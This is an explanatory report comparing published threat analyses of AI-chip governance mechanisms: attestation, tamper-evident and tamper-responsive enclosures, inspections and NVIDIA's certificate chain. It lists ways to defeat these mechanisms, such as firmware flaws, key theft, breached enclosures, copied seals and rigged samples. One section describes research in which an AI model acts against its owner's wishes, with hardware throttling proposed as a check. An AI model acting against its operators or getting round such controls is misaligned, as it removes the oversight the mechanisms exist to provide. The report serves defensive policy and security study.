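# Published threat analyses of governance mechanisms built into AI chips

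## The proposals and the attackers they were designed against

On-chip governance mechanisms report or limit how or where somebody uses an AI chip. They are built into the chip, its housing or its firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's own components. Comparable features are common in other products. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of the iPhone, where Apple uses one to block unauthorised applications. Google uses another to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Since January 2024, several research groups have proposed such mechanisms for the chips that train and run AI models, mostly to help governments enforce export controls or verify agreements about AI.

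The same groups also wrote about how the mechanisms could fail. In security engineering, a threat analysis sets out who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. The analyst first decides who counts as an attacker, and the design then tends to end up relying on the people and machines left out of that role.

### AI chips and why governments take an interest in them

AI chips, or accelerators, do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. NVIDIA designs most of those in use and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, though AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei have competing designs. In a data centre, the chips work in large groups. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes NVIDIA's NVL72, a one- or two-rack system with 72 chips, ordinary processors, network cards that connect it to other racks, and a small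 management computer that monitors the hardware. Several of these parts, which come from more than one company, run their own firmware.

Training a leading model takes many such racks. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with about half the bandwidth between chips. Anyone trying to restrict training on that scale, or to evade the restrictions, has to deal with thousands of chips at once.

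Governments want to know where AI chips are so they can enforce export controls. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) explains that the rules are hard to enforce because neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials can reliably learn who holds a chip after export or what the holder does with it. The department keeps a list of banned buyers, but a smuggler can set up a new shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to get it listed. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

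The total may be much larger. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites analysts' estimates that over a million of NVIDIA's deliberately downgraded chips have reached China through grey markets. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require "chip security mechanisms" on controlled chips before export. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that location verification appeals to regulators because knowing where chips are would let them focus a small enforcement staff on suspicious cases.

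Interest in what a chip runs comes from a different kind of rule, one based on how much computation is used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. A US executive order of October 2023, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report large training runs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that such rules rely on figures developers supply, and that none of the governments concerned has set up an independent technical way to check them. Agreements between states are even harder to check. Petrie and Aarne argue that there may be no outside body that every party would allow to look deeply into its AI programme.

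### How a chip answers a challenge

Nearly all the proposals rely on digital signatures. Each device has two linked numbers, a secret key that it uses to sign messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures but not to forge them.

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a chip in a distant data centre is the one its owner registered, and whether it runs approved firmware. The chip holds its own secret key, called the device identity key. The inspector has a list of registered chips' public keys. The exchange goes as follows.

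1. The inspector sends a random number *r* that nobody has used before.
2. The chip computes *h*, a short fingerprint of the firmware that it loaded at start-up. Any change to the firmware would give a different fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the two together, *s* = Sign(secret key, *r*, *h*), and sends back *h* and *s*.
4. The inspector checks *s* with the public key, and compares *h* with the reference values, which are the published fingerprints of approved firmware.

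The signed reply is an attestation. Because *r* is new each time, the owner cannot replay an earlier, honest reply. A valid reply shows that something holding the secret key signed *h* after the inspector sent *r*. The inspector must still trust that the key never left the chip and that *h* describes the firmware actually running.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, starts from the possibility that someone with physical access extracts a chip's key, after which another machine could impersonate the chip.

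The belief about the firmware depends on how the chip starts up. With secure boot, each piece of firmware checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece before running it. A measured boot also records fingerprints of the firmware as it loads. The chain of checks starts from the root of trust, which consists of keys and code that the manufacturer fixes in the chip and that nothing earlier can check. According to NVIDIA, the H100's root of trust is on the chip itself. The chip goes through a secure and measured boot, opens a protected session with software on the server's main processor, and produces a signed set of measurements.

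So existing chips can already do something close to the exchange with the inspector, but they do it for cloud customers, who mainly need protection from other customers and from the cloud company's software. A RAND working paper from January 2024, which Ansari quotes, found that the features of NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Petrie and Aarne add that if a device lacks the right defences, an attacker can get unauthorised firmware past the signature check by physically inducing a fault during it.

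Even this small example has several trusted parties, meaning people, organisations, keys or servers whose failure or dishonesty would defeat the mechanism. The manufacturer put the secret key into the chip and might have kept a copy. Somebody signs the firmware, somebody publishes the reference values, and somebody keeps the list of public keys. Anyone who can add an entry to that list can make a nonexistent chip pass inspection.

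### The main documents

CNAS (2024) released *Secure, Governable Chips* with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank. In the same month, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the working paper that Ansari quotes. RAND, which calls the mechanisms "hardware-enabled mechanisms", also published the proceedings of a workshop on them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, covers one mechanism, a way to confirm cryptographically that a chip is where its owner says it is. In December, CNAS (2024) published a primer on the subject for policymakers.

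The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would add a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The processor would observe the chip and check its use against rules that can change over time. The enclosure would reveal tampering or disable the chip in response to it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) gave an interim account. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the three fuller parts that followed.

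| Date | Document | Authors | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | CNAS, *Secure, Governable Chips* | Onni Aarne, Tim Fist, Caleb Withers | Introduces on-chip governance and sketches an example design for data-centre chips |
| January 2024 | RAND working paper WR-A3056-1; also workshop proceedings CF-A3056-1 | Gabriel Kulp and colleagues (working paper) | Looks for technical features that could justify exempting chips from export controls |
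| 2024 | IAPS, *Location Verification for AI Chips* | Brass and Onni Aarne | Compares ways to verify a chip's location |
| December 2024 | CNAS, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* | Tim Fist, Tao Burga, Vivek Chilukuri | Summarises the earlier CNAS work and recommends research funding, incentives and standards |
| April 2025 | FlexHEG Parts I to III | James Petrie and Onni Aarne (Part II) | Part I gives the motivation, Part II the technical options and threat models, Part III the uses in treaties |

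Some of the same people worked on several of these documents. Aarne worked on the first CNAS report, the IAPS report and flexHEG. Kulp and Petrie both contributed to a later workshop report, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which says the mechanisms must withstand attackers up to the level of states. Because of this overlap, agreement among the documents about who the attacker is is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

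### Willingness to be caught, and resources

CNAS uses the word "adversary" for anyone who tries to circumvent or compromise a mechanism. Its report explicitly includes actors who are not enemies in any wider sense, such as a company evading a regulation. It distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts, and the IAPS report adopts the same three.

In a minimally adversarial context, nobody makes much effort to defeat the mechanism. A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects to escape detection, while an open adversary does not mind being detected. These classes require different hardware. Hardware that shows signs of tampering can be enough against a covert adversary, provided that inspectors check it. Those signs won't deter an open adversary, so the chip has to stop working before the attacker gets control of it.

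CNAS proposes a staged rollout, in roughly this order. Firmware updates could come first, as an extra precaution on chips already bound for countries where diversion is likely. Tamper-evident devices would follow, for places that inspectors can visit. The last stage would be chips so hard to attack that inspections matter less. The report estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware. It leaves the detailed analysis of attackers to the Commerce Department, which it asks to study specific threat models for different export destinations with help from the intelligence agencies. It also suggests a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips.

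Ansari sorts attackers by their resources. Commercial actors want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. Their attacks are mostly logical, such as altering firmware where secure boot is weak or reshaping a workload so that a classifier mislabels it. Existing techniques can in principle deal with these attacks. Well-resourced groups outside government can also carry out selective physical attacks with commercially available equipment, such as inferring a secret from a chip's power consumption. States have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits.

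Ansari doubts that states would use those laboratories on a whole fleet, because working on thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible even for them. Ansari sees a greater danger in a state inserting a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacture, which would reach every chip in a production run.

The CNAS classes rank attackers by their willingness to be caught and Ansari's tiers rank them by resources, so every attacker has a place on both scales. Overlooking either scale can lead to the wrong standard of security. Ansari concludes that hardware should make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and non-state groups, and should leave detectable evidence when a state attacks its own chips, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. Detectable evidence is a sensible standard for a state that would be embarrassed by discovery.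 But when a state has decided to leave a treaty and keep its chips running, evidence of tampering adds little to what the other parties already know.

### FlexHEG's six attacks and four scenarios

The second flexHEG report goes further than either of these schemes, because it describes particular attacks and then asks who would use them. Petrie and Aarne list six types:

1. exploiting flaws in firmware;
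2. exploiting gaps in the rules that the guarantee processor checks, so that it misclassifies a workload;
3. tampering physically with the parts that restrict the chip, for example to reset a count of the operations performed;
4. using backdoors that somebody inserted during design or manufacture;
5. secretly changing how chips are connected, for example to join two clusters that are supposed to be separate;
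6. attacking the infrastructure that authorises flexHEG devices, for example by stealing its keys.

They place these in four scenarios. In the domestic oversight scenario, the attacker is an AI developer acting covertly. Petrie and Aarne expect only a few trusted employees to take part, because each additional person might become a whistleblower. If inspectors check chips at random, the developer has to make its tampering hard to detect or limit it to a few devices that it can plausibly report as lost. Frequent hardware faults may make such reports more believable, though Petrie and Aarne do not draw this inference. Meta's Llama 3 run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to hardware problems.

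Their own historical example also doesn't quite fit the small conspiracy they expect, since dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the modifications that let the company's cars falsely pass emissions tests.

In treaty verification, the attacker is a state that still acts covertly, because open cheating would leave nothing to verify. It might assign hundreds of specialists to the attack. In treaty enforcement, the hardware has to hold a country to its commitments even after the country decides to break them, so the attacker may be a state that acts openly and has thousands of experts looking for flaws.

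In the fourth scenario, the chip's owner is the one who needs protection. The attackers are outsiders or rogue employees who want to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

How many chips the attacker needs differs greatly between these cases. One compromised device may be enough to steal weights, whereas escaping a licensing scheme could mean modifying thousands or millions. For hardware attacks, Petrie and Aarne write, the outcome depends on the success rate, the equipment available, and the time and cost of each modification. A simple formula, which is an illustration and not theirs, puts most of this together:

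total cost ≈ *F* + *N* × *c* / *p*

Here *F* is the one-off cost of finding a working attack, *N* is the number of chips the attacker needs, *c* is the cost of each attempt and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. For example, an attacker who needs 16,000 chips, the size of Meta's cluster, would have to make about 20,000 attempts if each cost $5,000 and had an 80 per cent chance of success (both values are invented). Those attempts would cost $100 million on top of *F*. If every failure destroyed a chip, the attacker would also lose 4,000 chips. Stealing weights from a single device would cost little more than *F*. So would exploiting a firmware flaw across the whole fleet, because *c* would be close to zero. The expected penalty for being caught, which rises with *N*, is an added cost only for covert attackers.

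The formula also helps locate a disagreement. Ansari thinks that physical attacks by states do not scale. Petrie and Aarne think that a state that found a hardware weakness could set up a systematic process to disable the mechanism on many chips. The two views are compatible if they concern different attacks. Ansari is writing about editing circuits inside each chip, which has a very high *c*. Defeating one known weak part in the same way every time might have a much lower *c*. Which case applies depends on the design, so knowing that the attacker is a state does not settle it.

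Petrie and Aarne aim to make circumvention not worth it for most actors in most circumstances, rather than to achieve perfect security. Inspections, intelligence agencies and rewards for whistleblowers would help. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent because they think it made secret violations less worthwhile, even though its verification was imperfect. It is an awkward precedent, because the Soviet Union ran a very large secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the convention.

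### When the attacker is the AI model

All the attackers described so far are people. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) criticise earlier proposals for focusing on people who are not authorised to hold the chip. They are concerned about an AI model that runs on an authorised chip, for an honest owner, and acts against the owner's wishes. They call such a model an insider threat because it uses permissions it was given. Location checks and operating licences would not detect this threat, since the chip is in the right place and its owner is entitled to use it.

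The proposed remedy is hardware that can slow the chip while it runs. In simulations of an NVIDIA A100, cutting one type of on-chip memory to an eighth of its normal capacity reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. The size of the cut is adjustable, so an operator who is unsure whether a model is dangerous could slow it without shutting down everything else on the chip.

The adversary in this threat model may be an AI model, a malicious human or both. The AI model can execute code, rewrite the programs it runs on the chip and interact with the operating system. The human may also have physical access. Ma and Forzani assume, however, that neither can alter the chip's hardware and that software has no interface to the throttling controls. Ruling out hardware changes is reasonable for an AI model confined to software, but for a human it removes the hardest part of the problem, since the attacker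 who worries Ansari, Petrie and Aarne is a person with physical access and a good laboratory. The throttling design therefore adds AI models to the range of attackers considered but excludes people who can alter the chip.

### Which side the attacker is on

In most of these threat models, the attacker owns the chip, operates it, or governs the country where it sits, though the papers do not set out the pattern in this form. In the CNAS design, a security module blocks any chip that lacks valid firmware or, where the rules require one, an up-to-date operating licence. A manufacturer or regulator would renew the licence, and the attacker is whoever wants to run the chip without it. In the IAPS report, regulators look for stolen or missing chips. Tee and Happel worry that people with physical access to a chip could extract its keys. Manufacturers, regulators and server operators appear mainly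 as the people the mechanism serves.

Chip buyers may see the manufacturer and its government as the possible attackers, and the mechanism as their means of attack. In July 2025, according to CSIS, Chinese authorities summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. American authors know this objection. CNAS cites the warning example of the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device that was supposed to increase security but contained a backdoor that let officials reach private data. The December paper answers that good designs need no secret monitoring, but a suspicious buyer would still want some way to check that a design has none.

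FlexHEG departs furthest from the common pattern because it is meant to be hardware that rival states can all rely on, and each state will regard the others as possible attackers, including those that helped to build it. Petrie and Aarne therefore set the goal that flexHEG contain no backdoors for surveillance or control and no deliberate security flaws, and that third parties can verify this. They warn that a state taking part in the design could introduce subtle weaknesses, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one specific kind of laser attack, and that protecting against such weaknesses with confidence may be very difficult.

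They also consider sabotage through the mechanism. A hidden function might shut down a rival's chips on a signal, or introduce small errors that slow the rival's research, much as the Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. In both cases the chip's owner is the victim. Two of the six attack types, backdoors and attacks on the authorising infrastructure, involve chip designers, factories and whoever holds the keys rather than the data centre. Ansari rules out chip-by-chip attacks as too expensive and is also left with the supply chain.

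### Four degrees of scrutiny

The documents examine some trusted parties closely and ignore others. Four levels are enough to record the difference, though the documents do not use this scale themselves.

- **Not named.** The mechanism needs the party, but the document does not mention it. An account of the inspector's challenge would do this to the keeper of the public-key list if it explained the signature and said nothing about where the list came from.
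- **Named as an assumption.** The document mentions the party and takes its good behaviour or soundness as given. Ma and Forzani allow for "a trusted authority" outside the chip that sends the signal to slow it down. They consider that an attacker might intercept or block the signal, and they require cryptographic proof of its origin, but the authority's honesty is a starting point.
- **Analysed.** The document explains how the party could fail or cheat, and what would follow or help. Petrie and Aarne treat the maker of the guarantee processor this way. They suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips, or buying processors from three manufacturers and letting two outvote one. They also note that more suppliers may mean more chances for a single bad processor to sabotage the chip.
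- **Tested.** Somebody has tried to make the actual party or component fail, and has published the result. Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, belongs here, since researchers have broken it repeatedly, as Ansari recounts.

The label "tested" covers failures as well as passes, as the case of SGX shows. If a paper lists key theft among other attacks without covering who holds the keys or what a thief could do with them, the key holder counts only as named rather than analysed.

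## Enclosures, seals and the people who inspect them

Signatures and secure boot protect a chip only while nobody can tamper with its internals, and the attacker usually has the chip in its own building. Several proposals therefore put a physical barrier around the chip and send people to inspect it.

A tamper-evident barrier only reveals an attack, while a tamper-responsive one responds to it, for example by deleting keys. O'Gara and colleagues reserve the term "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat, so a housing could be tamper-proof against a smuggler but not against a state.

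### What the enclosure senses and does

For tamper evidence, *Part II* of the flexHEG reports (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras already used to monitor nuclear material. A tamper-evident enclosure probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism, but it doesn't disable a chip after tampering, so the chip keeps running until somebody inspects the seal. DeepSeek's 56-day training run would fit between two quarterly inspections. The *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers tamper evidence unsuitable where misuse has to stop at once.

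A tamper-responsive enclosure has to detect an attack without an inspector. In one design, the wall contains a mesh or a conductor folded back and forth, and a circuit inside continuously measures its capacitance or resistance, which changes if the wall is cut or pierced. Another design sends radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and detects changes in how they travel, though its developers had tried it only against metal probes when Petrie and Aarne wrote. Sensors can also check for lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and rapid temperature changes. If several sensors can each trigger the response alone, an attacker can't prevent it by disabling just one of them.

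The right response to a breach depends on what the enclosure protects. If it protects model weights, the device should delete the data and keys, and other people need to learn of the breach before the chip is used again. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that somebody investigate when one fails to arrive. If the enclosure enforces a limit on the chip's use, deleting data may leave the attacker with a working chip, so the response must permanently disable the chip before the attacker can use it. On existing hardware, capacitors could send a destructive surge through the chip. Designers of a new chip could add antifuses throughout its circuits, which are tiny connections that a high voltage permanently closes. A more experimental option is nanothermite, a reactive layer that burns the chip when an electric pulse ignites it.

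Sensors need power even when the chip is unplugged, so most of these designs need a battery. In the interim flexHEG design, losing battery power also triggers the response. O'Gara and colleagues consider keeping the power on during shipment too.

They also warn that false alarms could disrupt training in a large cluster. Suppose each enclosure raises a false alarm once in 100 years on average. A cluster with 10,000 enclosures would then have about two a week, and if the response is permanent, each false alarm would destroy a working chip. An attacker might also set off the alarms deliberately, so Petrie and colleagues require that nobody be able to trigger the response across many chips.

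### A key that the enclosure generates

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, turns small manufacturing differences into a secret number. Engineers usually build one from a chip's memory cells, but they can also use the enclosure's mesh, since no two meshes have exactly the same electrical properties.

1. With the enclosure closed, a circuit inside measures the mesh and computes a key from the result.
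2. The device encrypts something it needs, such as its firmware, with that key. It does not store the key when the power goes off.
3. At the next start, the circuit measures the mesh again. If the wall is intact, the same key results and the device can decrypt its firmware.
4. If somebody has cut the wall, the measurements give a different key, which decrypts nothing.

The enclosure therefore needs no battery while it is switched off. But while the chip runs, the key has to exist somewhere inside, where an attacker might try to read it. Computing the key may take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which the circuit first derives the key, then monitors the mesh and deletes the key and any decrypted data if it detects tampering. Designers could also place the sensitive wires so that nobody can reach them without destroying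 the PUF.

Petrie and Aarne point out that although each enclosure has its own key, the firmware behind it may be the same on every chip of that model, a weakness that better wiring would not fix. An attacker who gets one copy of the firmware, perhaps from a single rogue employee of the chip maker, can use it on all of those chips. The breached chips still could not sign attestations with the lost key, so inspectors could learn that something was wrong, but the owner could keep using the chips.

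### From one chip to a whole data centre

The enclosure could surround a chip, a circuit board, a tray of several boards, a rack or, in the extreme case, the whole data centre. A chip-scale enclosure can be added early in the supply chain, and reaching the logic inside would probably take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam, which can edit circuits. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit a particular chip, but they have more surface to defend, and one successful breach exposes every chip inside.

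Heat makes small enclosures difficult. Petrie and Aarne give a figure of up to 1,200 watts for one of NVIDIA's B200 chips, while much of the published research on tamper protection, according to O’Gara and colleagues, concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. A solid metal wall would have to carry the heat out. The temperature difference across such a wall is

Δ*T* = *q* × *L* / *k*

where *q* is the heat flowing through each unit of area, *L* the thickness and *k* the conductivity of the metal. Petrie and colleagues worked this out for 700 watts leaving a chip of 820 square millimetres through two centimetres of copper. The difference is 42°C, so the chip would reach 62°C in a room at 20°C. At 1,200 watts through the same area the difference would be about 73°C, though a chip that powerful may have more silicon to spread the heat over.

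The alternative is to put the cooling equipment inside the enclosure and let air or liquid through the wall. Air could pass through a metallised foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, while radio sensing checks that nobody has changed the foam's shape. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside and release its heat at the wall. Either design would need testing as part of the security barrier, because the openings that let heat out are obvious places to attack.

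For security, Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody could open an enclosure after its maker had closed it. But this would prevent repairs, and the more chips an enclosure holds, the sooner one of them fails. Manufacturers could include spare chips so that the system keeps working after a few failures. This is easier in NVIDIA's NVL72, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routing. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne would accept added costs of 1 to 2 per cent in typical conditions, 5 per cent if regulation required it and 20 per cent with high-level support. Spare chips alone could use up the 1 to 2 per cent.

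### What certification shows about state attackers

The best public evidence on strong enclosures comes from FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices that store cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four devices certified at level 4, the highest, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four. Researchers did extract a key from an older IBM device by exploiting its software, without opening the enclosure.

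This evidence is encouraging but limited. The certified devices are cryptographic processors rather than AI chips, and a state that had broken one would have strong reason to conceal it. The makers also publish little about their defences, which Petrie and Aarne attribute to the hardware industry's habit of relying on secrecy.

Assessments of flexHEG enclosures have also become less optimistic. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could, at a cost per device that was difficult to estimate. They cite no new experiment, so the change is best read as expert judgement. The cost per device is the most important number for controlling a large fleet, since an attack at $1,000 per chip would have very different consequences from one at $100,000.

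Ansari still prefers an enclosure to designs that scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, because engineers can concentrate their defences on one perimeter. However, this makes the enclosure a single point of failure.

### Why CNAS would start with tamper evidence

CNAS recommends a staged rollout, with tamper evidence before tamper-proofing, because tamper evidence is relatively feasible. The difficulty of stopping states supports this order. The estimate of 18 months to four years covers both measures. Until tamper-proofing is available, somebody must keep track of who owns the chips so that inspectors know where to go.

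Petrie and Aarne propose a similar first project, a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres, which they expect to be ready in one to three years. They estimate that adapting known methods would take only two to ten person-years of work. Hardware built into new chips would take far longer to have an effect. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari, citing the CNAS work, likewise adds four years for deployment to the development time. Technicians can add a seal to chips already in use, which avoids most of that wait.

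### When raising the cost is enough

Petrie and Aarne set the standard that cheating should cost more than it is worth. That standard is sound when the attacker needs thousands of chips and must open every enclosure separately. If opening each one takes a specialist several days and sometimes ruins the chip, a company that wants 16,000 unrestricted chips will find it cheaper to comply.

The cost of attacking each chip may fall, however. O'Gara and colleagues report that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are becoming cheaper, and that the methods chip factories use to diagnose faults also help attackers. They mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. The reports show that people will modify AI hardware in bulk when it is profitable, although converting an ordinary card is much easier than defeating a tamper-responsive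 enclosure. But owners replace their chips every two or three years, and attackers would have to start again if each generation fixed the flaws of the last.

Counting chips can also overstate the cost of defeating an enclosure design at scale, even if defeating it for a single chip is expensive, because the attacker's cost depends on how many enclosures must be breached. If each enclosure held an NVL72 rack, an attacker could get 16,000 chips with only 223 breaches. If encrypted firmware were the only obstacle to running a breached chip, one leaked copy of the decrypted firmware would remove that obstacle for the whole fleet.

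The argument fails when an attacker needs only one device. According to O'Gara and colleagues, frontier developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so a thief could justify spending millions to open a single enclosure that held a finished model. One extracted identity key may also be enough to impersonate a chip elsewhere. The argument also fails when a state expects a military advantage from cheating, because compliance then has no market price.

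*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, uses a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that a covert adversary has no reason to cheat when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught exceeds the expected gain. With a tamper-evident enclosure, the chance of detection depends almost entirely on the inspection.

### What 300 inspections can find

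Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 chips, each in its own enclosure, and that the operator has altered 100 of them. Inspectors choose 300 at random and recognise every altered enclosure they see. These numbers are an illustration and come from none of the published analyses. The chance that the inspectors miss all 100 is

*P*(miss) = C(9,900, 300) / C(10,000, 300) ≈ 0.047

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The inspectors therefore have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip after checking only 3 per cent of the fleet. On average they would find three.

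The same inspection succeeds 26 per cent of the time if the operator has altered ten chips, but only 3 per cent of the time if the operator has altered one. At 3 per cent, under Aumann and Lindell's rule, only a penalty above $3.3 billion would deter a thief who expected to gain $100 million from a single chip. If the damage stays visible, four inspections with fresh random samples would have a 70 per cent chance of catching an operator who had altered ten chips.

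The 95 per cent figure also assumes that nobody has rigged the random sample and that nobody can copy the seal. The next table keeps the 100 altered chips and changes the other assumptions.

| What happens | Chance of finding at least one altered chip |
|---|---|
| Random sample; inspectors recognise every altered enclosure | 95% |
| Inspectors recognise half of those they see | 78% |
| Inspectors recognise one in five | 45% |
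| To save time, inspectors pick four of the 139 racks at random and check all 288 chips in them; the altered chips are all in two racks | 6% |
| The operator knows the sample before altering any chips | 0% |
| The operator can replace a broken seal with a perfect copy | 0% |

An operator who learns only the night before which chips will be inspected has nearly the same advantage. About three of the 300 chips on the list will have been altered, and the operator has to deal only with those. It might report them as failed and already scrapped, so inspectors would need to treat every unavailable chip as a possible violation and demand its remains.

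Inspecting a larger sample does not help against copied seals. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they think it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre's chips without detection. That is plausible if attackers must work slowly by hand in front of cameras, but less so if the operator can order good copies in quantity and also controls the cameras, as data-centre operators normally do. Putting several different seals and sensors on each enclosure would at least force the operator to copy them all.

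### Makers, repairers and inspectors

Some later work relies less on the enclosure and more on guards and inspectors. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes a system that could be added to existing hardware and requires guards, access controls and inspections. It does not rely solely on seals, PUFs or hardware signing keys to defend against tampering and counterfeits. Inspectors would check that the devices were installed and wired correctly, but would not have to examine the silicon.

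The maker still matters wherever a seal counts as evidence, because it is best able to produce a duplicate. Petrie and Aarne consider the enclosure's designers as possible saboteurs and note that separate parties may need to make the enclosure and the guarantee processor. CNAS suggests that academic and commercial security laboratories could develop enclosures, with technical standards from the US standards agency NIST. Published standards would let outsiders test a design, which is difficult with today's certified devices because of the secrecy around them, but the standards would not show whether the maker had kept a spare set of seals.

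Maintenance staff have the best excuse for opening an enclosure. A large cluster needs regular repairs. Meta's Llama 3 training run had more than eight interruptions a day, though many of those would not have required anyone to touch a chip. Petrie and Aarne recognise that repairs could disguise tampering and call for "structured access protocols", but leave their design to future research. A workable protocol would have to settle who watches the technician, who closes the enclosure afterwards and who keeps the unused seals, because a broken seal proves very little if the operator's own staff do all three.

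Physical inspection is the only verification method that Ansari rates as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Ansari also cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues, whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and monitoring for active deception. They say this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Nobody has shown that inspectors would reliably catch a state determined to cheat.

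*Part II* assumes that the inspectors are honest. If ten people shared the work in the example above and chips were assigned to them at random, one corrupt inspector would remove 30 honest inspections and lower the probability of detection only from 95 to 94 per cent, but a corrupt person who draws up the inspection list could lower it to zero.

*Part II* refers several times to random inspections but does not specify who would draw the sample or how to keep it secret from the operator. The omission is odd because Petrie and Aarne carefully address a similar problem in network traffic. The devices they describe check randomly chosen blocks of data. These devices receive the random seed privately and keep their cryptographic hardware running constantly so that an attacker cannot tell which blocks they are checking.

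The same idea could be used to choose which chips to inspect. The inspectors and the operator could each write down a random number, exchange sealed copies, then open them at the door of the data centre and combine the two numbers to select the chips. Neither side could then control the choice or know it in advance. Someone would still have to make sure that no chip was moved between the draw and the inspection.

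## Chip identity keys and the services that check them

Even if an enclosure is unbroken, an inspector still needs to know which chip is inside, and has to rely on attestation between visits. Public information about NVIDIA's attestation system for cloud customers is enough to trace an attestation from the factory to the verification result, including who creates the keys and who vouches for them.

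### From the factory to the verdict

The system relies on certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. The signer may need a certificate as well, so certificates form a chain that ends at a root certificate. The root's owner signs that certificate itself, and everyone else has to accept it without further proof.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the chain for NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA publishes few technical details, so the team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, intercepted messages between the company's software and the chip and compared them with its patents. An attestation works roughly like this:

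1. During manufacture, the chip receives a unique device identity key, which fuses in the silicon store permanently. NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. At start-up, the chip combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce another secret, the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for it.
3. The verifier, a program in a protected part of the server's main processor, collects five certificates. Two come from the chip. NVIDIA's driver supplies the other three, including the root.
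4. Somebody might have tampered with the driver, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy. It then checks the signatures along the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has lost its validity.
5. The chip sends a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the fingerprint of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
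6. The verifier downloads the reference values for that version of the driver and firmware from another NVIDIA service, checks NVIDIA's signature on them and compares them with the report.

If every check succeeds, the customer can let the GPU start protected work. The permanent key signs only a certificate, and altered firmware produces a different attestation key.

Customers can run the verifier themselves or let NVIDIA run it. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a Remote Attestation Service that receives a chip's evidence and returns a signed verdict. According to NVIDIA, the service runs in an attested enclave in the cloud, so a customer who relies on its verdict about a chip also relies on the attestation of another processor. Intel sells a rival verification service that can check NVIDIA's GPUs locally, but Intel says the local version still needs reference values and certificate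 status from NVIDIA.

NVIDIA therefore controls almost every step. Even the verifier's own copy of the root certificate seems to come from NVIDIA, since NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users who lack the file to reinstall NVIDIA's attestation software. Some boards add a controller made by another company, Microchip, that checks the first piece of firmware before the GPU's own security processor starts.

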